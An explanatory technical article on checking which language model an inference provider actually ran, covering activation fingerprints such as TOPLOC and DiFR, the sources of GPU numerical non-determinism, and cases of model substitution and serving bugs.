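# Identifying a language model by its hidden states despite GPU non-determinism

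## Hidden states, fingerprints and the need to check a provider

A large language model consists of a fixed set of numbers, its weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input text. Most users don't have the weights. They send a prompt to a company, the provider, which runs the model on its own graphics processors (GPUs) and returns text. The text doesn't guarantee that the provider ran the model it advertises. One way to check is to use the model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers it computes on the way to each word. The provider sends a short summary of these vectors with the text. A verifier who has a trusted copy of the weights then recomputes the vectors and compares them with the summary. The summary is called an activation fingerprint because the entries of a hidden state are called activations.

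The comparison is not trivial because GPUs don't always give the same result for the same calculation. The same model given the same text produces slightly different numbers on another type of chip, or on the same chip when it is processing more requests at once. A useful check has to tolerate this harmless numerical noise and still catch a model that someone has swapped or compressed.

### One token's path through a transformer

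Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Most current models are decoder-only transformers, which have an input table, a stack of layers and an output head, as Modular's *How does LLM inference work* describes. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion weights, is a good example because much of the research on fingerprints uses it.

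The model first looks up the incoming token in a table and retrieves a vector of 4,096 numbers, the embedding. This vector then passes through 32 layers. In each layer, self-attention mixes in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their result to the vector that came in and do not replace it:

h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + feed-forward(l)

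Each token thus has one running vector that every layer contributes to, and the vector's value after layer l is the hidden state at that layer. After the last layer, the output head multiplies the final hidden state by a large matrix to produce one raw score, a logit, for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. A sampling routine converts the logits into probabilities and draws the next token. At temperature zero, a common setting for tests, it takes the token with the highest score.

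Choosing a token discards most of the information in the final hidden state. A choice among 128,000 tokens carries at most 17 bits, whereas a hidden state of 4,096 16-bit values occupies 65,536 bits. Those bits are far from independent, so the ratio overstates the difference, which is still large. Almost any competent model will complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", so the token reveals very little about which model was running. The hidden states of two separately trained models at that position, however, have nothing obvious in common. Similarly, compressing a model's weights slightly changes almost every activation but usually doesn't change the top-scoring token.

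*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) measures how many output tokens a verifier needs to tell a correctly served model from a copy with weights reduced to 4 bits. Fingerprints of the hidden states separated the two almost perfectly after 2 tokens (an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect separation). Using the output tokens alone took up to 300, even though the provider and verifier shared the random seed for sampling, which makes each token much more informative.

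### Prefill, decode and replay

A model generates its answer one token at a time, since each new token becomes part of the input for the next. This happens in two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the GPU runs all the prompt's tokens through the layers in parallel. For each token at each layer, it stores two vectors, a key and a value, in the KV cache, because the attention of later tokens will need them. In decode, the GPU runs only the newest token through the layers, reading the earlier tokens' keys and values from the cache, then produces the next token and repeats.

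Decode uses the hardware inefficiently. For each token, the GPU has to move the weights from its main memory to its computing units, where it does rather little arithmetic with them. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) identifies this data movement as the bottleneck of generation. Prefill, by contrast, moves the weights once for many tokens.

Once the whole answer exists, the verifier can compute its hidden states without generating it again step by step, because in a decoder-only transformer a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. If a prompt has 1,000 tokens and the answer has 500, the provider runs one prefill and then about 500 decode steps in sequence. In a replay, the verifier joins the prompt and answer into one input of 1,500 tokens and obtains the hidden states at all positions in a single prefill pass. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 3 to 5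 times higher throughput for prefill than for decode, so a check takes a fraction of the original computing time. Replaying only a random sample of answers reduces the verifier's work further.

During replay, the verifier's numbers can differ from the provider's even when both use the same type of GPU and neither has made a mistake. Prefill and decode perform the same mathematics, but the GPU may group the additions differently.

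### bf16 and quantization

How large such deviations are depends on the number format. Providers commonly run models in bf16, a format with 1 sign bit s, 8 exponent bits e and 7 mantissa bits m. Apart from a few special cases, the value of a bf16 number is

(−1)^s × 2^(e−127) × (1 + m/128)

For example, bf16 cannot represent 2.7 exactly. The sign bit is 0, and the exponent field is 128 (10000000 in binary), which gives a factor of 2. The mantissa would have to be 44.8, so the GPU rounds it to 45 (0101101) and stores 2 × (1 + 45/128) = 2.703125. The next lower bf16 number, with mantissa 44, is 2.6875. If one correct run produces 2.6952 before rounding and another produces 2.6954, the two values round in opposite directions because the midpoint lies between them. The stored activations then differ by 0.0156, almost eighty times the difference of 0.0002 before rounding, and later layers calculate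 with the rounded values. The older 16-bit format fp16 has 10 mantissa bits and the 32-bit format fp32 has 23, which makes their steps 8 and 65,536 times finer than those of bf16.

Quantization stores weights or cached keys and values in even fewer bits. The 8 billion weights of the example model take up about 16 gigabytes in bf16 and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits each, plus a little for scaling factors. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values within each group that shares a scaling factor. Providers have an obvious reason to quantize, because using less memory allows cheaper hardware and means moving less data per decoded token. But quantization also changes the model, sometimes noticeably.

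### Why checking is wanted

Ong and colleagues list the changes that providers make: lower-precision formats, KV cache compression, weights that they have pruned, merged or distilled, and hidden additions to the prompt that serve a commercial purpose. Many of these are legitimate ways to save money if the provider discloses them.

Some providers also substitute a different model outright. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited "shadow APIs", unofficial services that offer access to well-known commercial models, and found substitution widespread among the services examined. One of them sold "GPT-5" and, judging by its answers to probe questions, delivered GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Another sold GPT-4o-mini and seems to have delivered Qwen2.5-7B. Providers in the audit also switched models over time, so a single test at the start of a project would not have been enough. Replay could not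 have helped these customers, because OpenAI does not publish the weights of GPT-5 and outsiders cannot recompute its hidden states without them. The method suits models with public weights, or cases where the owner of the weights does the checking.

When a model's weights are public, error appears to be the more common problem. Karvonen and colleagues point to Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that many vendors serve. In one comparison, some vendors reached only 61–72% similarity to Moonshot AI's official service. This is a coarse measure, based on whether the model responds to a request with a tool call, which is a request to run an external function such as a search. In its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Moonshot AI sends the same 4,000 requests to each vendor and to the official service, and records which ones lead to tool calls. The similarity is the F1 score,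 the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the vendor's tool calls that the official service also made, and the share of the official service's tool calls that the vendor also made.

Because sampling is random, even the official service does not always match itself. In the results of 15 November 2025, its average agreement with itself was about 84% for one version of the model and 76% for another. Moonshot accepted vendors that scored above 80% on the first version and 73% on the second. A score of 70% is therefore much closer to normal than it sounds. Some vendors still fell clearly short, and the lowest scored 50.6%.

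A low score also doesn't show that the vendor changed the weights. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran the published K2 weights on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, and got 218 successful tool calls, compared with 1,286 from the official service. The count was low because vLLM dropped a setting that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's turn, it converted empty messages into stray text, and its parser rejected tool calls with slightly irregular names. After the fixes, the similarity score was 83.57%, about what the official service scores when compared with itself. Moonshot later reported, in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, that wrong sampling settings caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores users had sent in. Its newer test suite takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

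Comparing hidden states would have distinguished some of these faults from others. If the verifier builds the token sequence from the user's messages, a marker missing from the provider's prompt changes the hidden states after that point, and the fingerprints should differ. A parser that discards a valid tool call acts on finished text, so it doesn't change the hidden states.

The other case comes from a company serving its own model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* deals with faults that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025. From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change in load balancing. A misconfiguration on 25 August occasionally gave high probability to absurd tokens, so that Thai or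 Chinese characters turned up in answers to English questions. The third fault involved number formats directly. Anthropic's code computed probabilities in bf16, but the compiler for Google's TPU chips moved some operations to fp32, and parts of the program then disagreed about which token was the most likely. A rewrite meant to cure this exposed a defect in a fast approximate search for the top tokens, which returned completely wrong results, though only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. (Karvonen and colleagues run the last two faults together and attribute the foreign characters to the dropped tokens; in Anthropic's account they are separate.)

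Anthropic took weeks to find these faults. Its benchmarks did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and user complaints formed no clear pattern. A token-by-token comparison with a trusted reference is a much more direct test, although a comparison of hidden states alone would have missed the faulty search, which runs after the last hidden state.

### Three questions

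Hidden states can help to determine whether a particular model computed a particular output. They can also help to identify the hardware and software that ran the computation. Rounding errors make it harder to recognise the model, but they are useful evidence of the hardware and software because different chips and GPU programs can round in characteristic ways. Hidden states can also help to show whether one model derives from another, for instance by further training of someone else's published weights. An investigator can feed the same texts to both models and measure how closely their hidden states correspond. Such a measure is called a lineage fingerprint. This comparison need not involve a provider, and the differences of interest are far larger than rounding errors.

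### Why a hash or a full record will not do

The most rigorous answer to the first question would be a cryptographic proof that the provider carried out the computation as promised, but generating one takes too long for ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues report that zkLLM, a system that produces such proofs, needs 803 seconds per forward pass for a model with 13 billion weights. At one pass per token, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days.

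Another approach, which needs fewer resources, is to hash the activations. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into a short string, here 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same string. *VeriSplit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses hashing to check computations for household devices, such as a security camera that leaves image recognition to a nearby gaming PC. The PC runs the model, hashes the inputs and outputs of all layers, and combines the hashes step by step into one, the root of a Merkle tree. It sends the root to the camera along with the result, keeps the input and deletes the rest. Later, when the camera is idle, it can request the values of any layer. The PC runs the model again and returns those values with the few hashes needed to link them to the root. The camera confirms the link and repeats the layer's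 computation. This catches a PC that first used a model requiring less computation, because the PC sent the root before the camera requested a layer.

The scheme works only if the PC's second run exactly reproduces the values it hashed in the first, and the camera's own computation exactly matches them. Ong and colleagues object that GPU scheduling and reordered arithmetic break this condition. A hash function is designed so that changing one input bit alters about half of the output bits. The two versions of 2.7 above, with mantissas 0101100 and 0101101, differ in one bit, so their hashes are as different as those of two unrelated models. Such a change is also almost certain to occur. If, for illustration, noise independently changes one activation in a thousand, the chance that all 4,096 activations of a single token stay the same is 0.999^4096, or less than 2%.

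The provider could avoid the second run by keeping the original activations. The hash would then serve only to detect later tampering, and the verifier could compare the recorded numbers with some tolerance. The obstacle is then storage. Ong and colleagues calculate that, for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, the last hidden states of 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens each would take 6.7 terabytes (409.6 million tokens × 8,192 activations × 2 bytes). That covers only one of the model's 80 layers. The tokens themselves, at 4 bytes each, would take 1.6 gigabytes.

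A workable fingerprint therefore has to be nearly as short as a hash but change only slightly when the hidden state changes slightly. The amount of change to tolerate depends on how much two correct runs can differ.

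## Where numerical differences between runs come from

A computer rounds after almost every addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Three numbers in bf16 are enough to show this. Between 256 and 512, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 2 apart (2^8 × 1/128), so the format contains 256 and 258 but not 257. When a result falls exactly halfway between two neighbours, the standard rule picks the one whose last mantissa bit is 0, in this case 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore has no effect, but adding the two 1s first does:

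(256 + 1) + 1 → 256 + 1 → 256

256 + (1 + 1) → 256 + 2 → 258

Floating-point addition is not associative, so grouping the same numbers differently can change their sum. If one run gets 256 and another gets 258, the results differ by less than 1%, but subtracting 256 in the next step leaves 0 in one run and 2 in the other. This cancellation removes what the two results have in common and leaves only the rounding error. It happens often in neural networks because their sums mix positive and negative numbers.

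GPUs usually reduce this error by keeping the running total of bf16 products in fp32 and rounding to bf16 only when they store the result. With an fp32 total, both orders above give 258. Longer sums still depend on the order, though much less. In Llama 3.1 8B, one entry of a matrix product is typically a sum of 4,096 products, and adding them in two different orders can give totals that differ in the last few fp32 bits. Both totals usually round to the same bf16 number, but occasionally they round in opposite directions, like 2.6952 and 2.6954 in the earlier example. If the totals differ by δ and neighboring bf16 numbers are s apart, the chance of this is about δ/s, provided the totals are spread evenly between bf16 numbers.

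The share of stored values that differ varies widely. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran one layer of Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, on a 256-token input with two NVIDIA software libraries. On an H100 chip, 0.47% of the entries of one matrix product differed between the libraries, which is plausible for reordered fp32 sums. On an L40, 37% of the entries of another matrix product differed, typically by one or two steps. Reordered fp32 sums alone should not cause that many differences, so one of the libraries probably rounded partial sums to a coarser format.

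Runs can also differ in where they round. A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. If two operations run in separate kernels, the GPU rounds the intermediate result to bf16 between them. A fused kernel that performs both can keep the result in fp32 and round once. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) identifies three points where fusion moves the rounding: the encoding of token positions, the activation function in the feed-forward network, and the residual sum that adds each layer's contribution to the running vector. The δ/s estimate doesn't hold at these points because the values are not spread evenly between neighbouring bf16 numbers.

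### Random order and fixed order

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, argues that a common explanation of why GPUs give varying results misses the main cause. The paper calls this explanation the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis. A GPU divides a sum among many cores that work at the same time, and if the cores add their parts in the order they finish, that order changes from run to run.

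Atomic additions can make a program truly non-deterministic, so the same input can return different bits from one run to the next. An atomic addition lets any core add its part to a shared total as soon as the part is ready. The hardware guarantees that every part is added, but it doesn't guarantee the order.

Kernels that generate text rarely need atomic additions. When there are many rows to sum, each core can take whole rows and add each one in a fixed order. When several cores share a row, they can save their partial sums for a final step that adds them in a fixed order. In a short test from Thinking Machines, a GPU multiplies the same two bf16 matrices 1,000 times, and every result is bitwise identical. Another test multiplies a single row by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differ by up to 1,669 (the terms of the sum, up to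 a million each, largely cancel). Repeating the test gives the same difference, because the order of additions is fixed for each batch size but differs between these two. This is non-invariance, meaning that results repeat exactly under fixed conditions but change with batch size, kernel or hardware.

Cankaya found that repeated runs of whole models were also bitwise identical as long as the chip model, software versions, weight format, division of work among GPUs and batch size stayed the same. The tests covered models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, in formats from bf16 down to 4 bits and typically on inputs of 10,000 tokens. They used unmodified serving software with no settings to enforce determinism. A100 cards from two cloud companies also produced identical results.

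The exceptions involved kernels that unpack compressed weights. Cankaya ran a version of Qwen3 8B compressed with GPTQ, a quantization method. The results repeated exactly with Marlin, a kernel in vLLM. When Marlin was switched off, vLLM fell back on the exllama kernel, whose source code contains atomic additions, and the results varied from run to run. Kimi-K2-Thinking's results also varied, which Cankaya traced to the unpacking of its 4-bit weights.

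Batch size varies constantly on a busy server. Thinking Machines generated 1,000 answers to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then gave Feynman's place of birth, which 992 wrote as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company switched to batch-invariant kernels, whose result for one request doesn't depend on the other requests in the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. The GPU was still running its cores concurrently, so concurrency alone cannot have caused the variation.

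The common explanation is therefore right about rounding but, for most text generation, wrong about a race between cores. Thinking Machines illustrates this explanation with a passage that also appears in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which states that thread scheduling determines the order of additions. The paper's experiments don't test this claim, because they vary the batch size, the number of GPUs and the type of GPU, each of which can change the order without a race.

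The results look random to a customer either way, because the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. But the distinction matters to a verifier, because anyone who knows the conditions of the original run can reproduce the effects of a fixed order of operations.

### Batch size and split sums

A GPU multiplies matrices by dividing the result into rectangular tiles and assigning each tile to one of its multiprocessors. A common version of the H100 has 132 multiprocessors. If the result has 1,024 × 1,024 entries and each tile covers 128 × 128, there are only 64 tiles, and more than half of the multiprocessors would be idle. To avoid this, the software can use split-K, which cuts the sum for each entry, whose length is usually called K, into segments, computes them on different multiprocessors and adds the partial sums at the end. A larger batch produces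 more tiles and makes splitting unnecessary.

*CoRun* (2026) illustrates the effect with a row of four numbers. A kernel that splits the row in half computes (a + b) + (c + d), while one that adds the numbers in order computes ((a + b) + c) + d, which may round differently. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic form of split-K, in which the cores merge their partial sums by atomic addition. This would make the result truly non-deterministic. Cankaya's repeated runs gave identical results, which suggests that current libraries mostly use versions that add the partial sums in a fixed order.

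Batch size affects decode more than prefill. In prefill the input matrix has a row for every token of every request, but in decode it has only one row per request, so adding or removing a few requests changes its shape considerably. Cankaya found that prefill results stopped depending on batch size above roughly 4,000 tokens, apparently because the library used the same kernels beyond that point. In decode, neighbouring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave identical results, but less often as the text grew longer. Results depended on the number of other requests but not on their content.

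Some kernels are written so that their calculations depend directly on batch size. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, examined published kernels written by AI agents and confirmed violations of batch invariance in 19 of the 83 for which batch size was relevant. One example uses the batch size to set the number of pieces it splits each request's cached tokens into. For long texts, it makes 64 pieces when a request runs alone, 9 in a batch of eight and 2 in a batch of 64.

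### Attention and the KV cache layout

Most sums in a transformer have a fixed length, such as 4,096. Those in attention run over all earlier tokens, so they grow with the text. For each token, attention computes a weighted average of the values v(i) of the tokens it can see, with weights that depend on scores s(i):

output = Σ exp(s(i)) · v(i) / Σ exp(s(i))

FlashAttention, a widely used family of attention kernels, processes tokens in blocks. It keeps running totals for both sums and rescales them when a later block contains a higher score. Moving the block boundaries therefore changes the order of additions and the rescaling.

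Thinking Machines gives an example with 128 tokens and blocks of 32. If the kernel processes all the tokens together, it uses four blocks. If it processes 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones separately, it uses five, three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. A replay creates the same kind of mismatch. The provider had 999 tokens in its cache when it generated the 1,000th, but the verifier's prefill starts with an empty cache.

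Serving programs also let users choose the attention kernel, or backend. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only this setting and got different text on 39 to 55% of prompts.

### Several GPUs

Large models often need more than one GPU, and tensor parallelism splits each matrix multiplication among them. For a sum of 4,096 products, two GPUs might add 2,048 each and four GPUs 1,024 each before combining their partial sums, so the order of additions depends on the number of GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) makes the result independent of that number by fixing the order of additions both within each GPU and between GPUs.

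Pipeline parallelism adds no sums that could change the results, because each GPU computes whole layers and passes the finished hidden states to the next. Cankaya ran Mistral Small 3 this way on one, two and four A100s and got identical results.

### The chip and its software

The chip's circuits can also affect the result. NVIDIA GPUs multiply matrices in tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers and add up the products. NVIDIA doesn't fully document this arithmetic, so Badash, Boneh and colleagues worked it out in *Hawkeye* (2026) by feeding in chosen numbers. For blocks with 16 products per sum, the A100 adds the first eight to the running total and then adds the other eight, while the H100 adds all 16 in a single step. In each step, the circuit aligns the numbers to the largest one and cuts off bits that fall below a fixed width. A small number added alongside a large one can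 therefore be lost, even if another large number then cancels the large one.

Badash and colleagues give an example in fp16:

65504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001

The correct answer is 0.002. An A100 returned 0.0020 and an L40S returned 0. The L40S lost both 0.001 terms because, next to 65,504, its tensor core keeps nothing smaller than about 0.002. The same paper finds that the A100's tensor cores have the same structure, so both chips should have returned 0 if each had added all four products in one step. Probably the software used a different kernel or arranged the numbers differently on the A100, so that the large terms cancelled first. The example shows that two chips can return completely different results for a simple sum, but it doesn't show that their tensor cores are the cause.

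GPUs also have special function units, which use lookup tables to compute exponentials, reciprocals and square roots quickly. Attention needs exponentials, and the normalization step in each layer needs a reciprocal square root. Cankaya found that these units always return the same result for the same input, but that it can differ from the correctly rounded result by up to two units in the last place. The tables differ between chip designs. Since the errors are in the last bits of fp32, they matter only if they change how a later value is rounded to bf16.

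Chips that share a design can produce identical hidden states, as an H100 and an H200 did in Cankaya's test with Qwen2.5-7B. An A100 and an A40 produced different hidden states in the same test, although both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation.

Much of the variation between chips comes from the choice of kernel. Some software picks a kernel by timing several candidates and keeping the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran such a search on an A100, an L40S and an H100, and it selected the same configuration on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on one device changed the choice for one of the nine, because the fastest candidates were nearly tied. A server that repeats its search after a restart could therefore produce slightly different numbers on the same hardware, even without atomic additions.

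Software updates can also change which kernel is used. Cankaya compared versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, on A100s. The hidden states of Qwen2.5 7B differed by 1–5%, measured as the length of the difference vector divided by the length of the hidden state. Cankaya attributes this to changes in how NVIDIA's matrix library selects kernels. Versions 12.8 and 12.9 gave identical results in all 29 layers sampled, and NVIDIA listed no relevant changes for the A100 between them.

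### Which causes matter most

In Cankaya's rough ranking, number format and quantization have the largest effect, followed by the attention implementation and then the chip model. Prefill versus decode, batch size and the number of GPUs in tensor parallelism have the smallest effect.

Some of the supporting measurements compare a run on one chip with a replay on another, with the difference caused by the chip alone set to 1. A different attention implementation raised the difference to 10.5 in prefill and 5.0 in decode. Two 4-bit quantization methods, AWQ and GPTQ, differed by 26.7 and 21.0. A wrong batch size had practically no effect, giving 1.08 and 1.03. This is encouraging for fingerprinting, because a verifier wants to detect quantization but not batch size. The large effect of the attention implementation is less convenient, because that choice is normally harmless.

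The ranking is only a guide, because several of these ratios come from output probabilities rather than hidden states, which vLLM does not readily expose. Yuan and colleagues also compared the smaller causes and found that the probability of the chosen token tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, more with small batches than with large ones, and slightly more on A100s than on L40S cards. They tested one model for this comparison, and their explanations for the pattern are conjectures.

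### From one layer to the next

An early error stays in the running vector unless a later layer happens to cancel it. Later layers also compute with the altered vector and add rounding errors of their own. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) derives a simple estimate. Suppose layer l introduces a relative error of at most ε × C(l), where ε is 2^−8 for bf16 and C(l) is a factor of around 1. If errors never cancel, the total after L layers is about

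ε × (C(1) + C(2) + … + C(L))

The numerical difference between two runs grows roughly in proportion to depth. The paper measured the distance between the hidden states of a bf16 run and an fp16 run of TinyLlama, which has 22 layers, and found that it rose linearly from 0.002 at the start to 0.92 at the end. Two runs in the same format should differ less. Hidden states also tend to get larger in norm with depth, so part of the rise reflects their scale.

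Rounding errors spread from token to token through the KV cache, because every later token that attends to a stored key or value uses the rounded number. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared ordinary cached decoding with a version that recomputes the whole text for each new token. In a controlled test on three models, the two methods chose different tokens about 1% of the time in fp16 and never in fp32, which supports rounding as the cause. The paper's main experiment found divergences about a hundred times larger, which would make the two sets of predictions almost unrelated. These divergences don't fit the controlled test, and rounding is unlikely to fully explain them.

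### When a rounding error selects a different expert

In the models discussed so far, a tiny change in a layer's input usually causes a small change in its output, but in mixture-of-experts models it can cause a larger one. These models replace the feed-forward network in a layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores process the token. If two experts are almost tied for the last available place, a difference in the final bits can change which one is chosen, and therefore which weights are applied to the token.

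*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) measured how often this happens in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with SGLang, a serving program, then ran the same tokens through Megatron, a training program. About 10% of the routers' choices differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The output probabilities also differed more than twice as much as for Qwen3-8B, a dense model (one without experts). Making Megatron reuse SGLang's expert choices halved this difference, bringing it almost to the dense model's level, so expert swaps caused most of the extra discrepancy. Two runs of the same serving software would probably differ less than these two quite different programs did.

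*MoE Pretraining* (Xin, 2026) shows that swaps begin at near-ties. Xin trained small models several times, changing only the order of additions. Early in training, before the weights had drifted apart, a choice that changed between runs almost always had a smaller gap between the competing experts than one that didn't. Near-ties made up 2.7% of choices in a model with 8 experts and 23% in a model of the same total size with 64. The models had at most 117 million weights, so these percentages may not apply to large finished models. But recent models tend to have many small experts, which should make them more prone to swaps.

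Routing makes a model more sensitive to small numerical differences, but it is not itself random. In Cankaya's repeated runs, mixture-of-experts models such as GLM-4.6 gave bitwise identical output probabilities on contexts of about 120,000 tokens, with Kimi-K2-Thinking as the exception mentioned above. When conditions change, however, even an honest provider may sometimes send a hidden state much further from the verifier's than rounding alone would explain.

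### From hidden states to text

Small numerical differences can change the generated text when two tokens are almost equally likely. Cooper and colleagues found that, in bf16, changing the chip typically shifted the gap between the top two tokens' scores by 0.06, and that this gap was below 0.1 at about 1% of positions. A 1,000-token answer therefore has around ten positions where changing the chip could plausibly alter the text. Once one token differs, the model continues from different text. Across three models and four benchmarks, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different answers on at least two of the three chips tested, even at temperature zero.

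The effect on benchmark scores can be large. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature zero in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics contest was 9.15 percentage points in bf16. The paper's abstract describes this as "up to 9% variation", which understates the spread, because a standard deviation of that size across 12 results means the best and worst were at least 17 points apart. The length of the model's answer to a given problem had a standard deviation of 9,189 tokens on average. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write out long chains of reasoning, that figure was only 211 tokens. In fp32, both models' accuracy and answer length were stable on this contest.

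This branching doesn't affect a replay, which uses the provider's tokens throughout. The thousands of tokens in Yuan and colleagues' results therefore don't indicate how far apart two fingerprints will be. The relevant figures are the differences in hidden states, such as the 1–5% between CUDA versions.

A replay requires exactly the same input, and a difference in the input can look like numerical noise. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template of Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When a series of tests ran past midnight, the changed date alone made as many as 37.6% of prompts appear to diverge between GPUs. A verifier who rebuilds a prompt the next day could likewise end up comparing runs on different inputs.

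## Fingerprints from the largest activations

TOPLOC, a method by Ong and colleagues, builds a fingerprint from only the largest activations in a model's last hidden states. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens of an answer. Prime Intellect, the company behind TOPLOC, trains models partly on outside contributors' GPUs, so it has to check the work they send in.

TOPLOC is a form of locality-sensitive hashing. A locality-sensitive hash function, unlike a cryptographic one, is likely to give similar inputs the same or similar outputs. Search engines use such functions to find near-identical web pages. In TOPLOC, two sets of hidden states are similar if their largest activations are in the same places and have nearly the same values.

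### Why the largest activations

The method assumes that rounding errors disturb large activations less than small ones, relative to their size. Every layer mixes all the activations of a token, so an error in one spreads to the others, and the errors in small activations can be about as big as those in large ones. If two correct runs differ by δ at an activation whose size is between 2^e and 2^(e+1), the two results have different exponents only if a power of two falls between them. This happens with probability about δ/2^e if all sizes in that range are equally likely. With δ = 0.02, the probability is 0.25% for an activation between 8 and 16, but 32% for one between 1/16 and 1/8.

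The advantage is smaller than this suggests, because the steps between bf16 values are wider for larger numbers. Between 8 and 16 they are 0.0625, so storing a large activation adds a rounding error roughly proportional to its size. Whether large activations are more stable therefore has to be measured. Ong and colleagues ran 2,000 queries and counted how often exponents differed among the 64 largest activations, then among larger sets, up to the 4,096 largest. The differences were concentrated among the smaller activations.

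Bigger activations also make the selection fairly stable. An activation far above the cut-off stays selected even if rounding shifts it slightly. Only activations close to the cut-off can drop out and be replaced by others.

Mantissas are less stable than exponents, and Ong and colleagues found that mantissa errors grow with a token's position in the text. This is consistent with rounding errors carrying forward through the KV cache. So even if the provider is honest, the end of a long answer tends to match less closely than the beginning.

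### From activations to a polynomial

In Llama 3.1 8B, the last hidden states of 32 tokens contain 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 activations. The provider puts them in one row and picks the 128 with the largest absolute values, about 0.1% of the total. Each has an index, which is its position in the row, and a value in bf16. The provider treats the 16 bits of the value as a whole number. The value 2.703125 from the earlier example, with sign 0, exponent 128 and mantissa 45, becomes 128 × 128 + 45 = 16,429.

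The provider could send this list. An index up to 131,071 needs 17 bits and a value needs 16, so 128 pairs would take 528 bytes. TOPLOC halves this by leaving out the indices, which the verifier finds when it recomputes the hidden states. Exactly one polynomial of degree 127 or less passes through 128 points with different x-coordinates. If the indices are the x-coordinates and the values are the y-coordinates, the polynomial's 128 coefficients encode all the values.

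With ordinary decimal numbers, a polynomial of such a high degree would be very sensitive to rounding. TOPLOC instead calculates with whole numbers modulo a prime just below 65,536, keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. This makes the calculation exact, and each coefficient fits into 2 bytes.

The indices are still too large for this arithmetic, because they go up to 131,071. The provider looks for a second, smaller divisor that leaves a different remainder for each of the 128 indices, and uses the remainders as x-coordinates. Such a divisor is easy to find, since two indices share a remainder only if they differ by a multiple of the divisor. The verifier also needs the divisor, so the provider sends it with the coefficients, which makes the fingerprint 2 + 128 × 2 = 258 bytes. The size depends only on how many activations the provider keeps. In an example from the public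 software library by Ong and colleagues, keeping four activations gives fingerprints of 10 bytes.

A toy case with three activations shows the procedure. Suppose the largest activations are at indices 5, 12 and 20, and their values are 3, 7 and 1. Dividing the indices by 5 won't do, because 5 and 20 both leave 0. Dividing by 6 leaves 5, 0 and 2, which are all different. The polynomial therefore has to pass through the points (5, 3), (0, 7) and (2, 1). With 17 as the prime, the provider looks for three coefficients a, b and c such that

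a = 7

a + 2b + 4c = 1 (modulo 17)

a + 5b + 25c = 3 (modulo 17)

The solution is a = 7, b = 8 and c = 3, which gives the polynomial

P(x) = 7 + 8x + 3x² (modulo 17)

At x = 5, for instance, the sum is 7 + 40 + 75 = 122. Dividing by 17 leaves the required remainder of 3, since 122 = 7 × 17 + 3. The provider sends the divisor 6 and the coefficients 7, 8 and 3.

### The comparison

The verifier replays the prompt and the answer, takes the last hidden states of the same 32 tokens and finds its own 128 largest activations. It divides their indices by the provider's divisor, evaluates the polynomial at the remainders and compares the results with its own values.

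If the verifier in the toy case also finds its largest activations at 5, 12 and 20, the polynomial returns 3, 7 and 1. Now suppose that the activations at 20 and 21 were almost equal, and that rounding has put 21 ahead in the verifier's run. Index 21 leaves a remainder of 3, and

P(3) = 7 + 24 + 27 = 58 = 3 × 17 + 7

so the polynomial returns 7. This has nothing to do with the activation at index 21 or with the one at index 20. (That it equals the value at index 12 is a coincidence, which is common with only 17 possible results.) A slipped index thus almost always counts as a mismatch, however small the rounding error that caused it. The other two activations still match.

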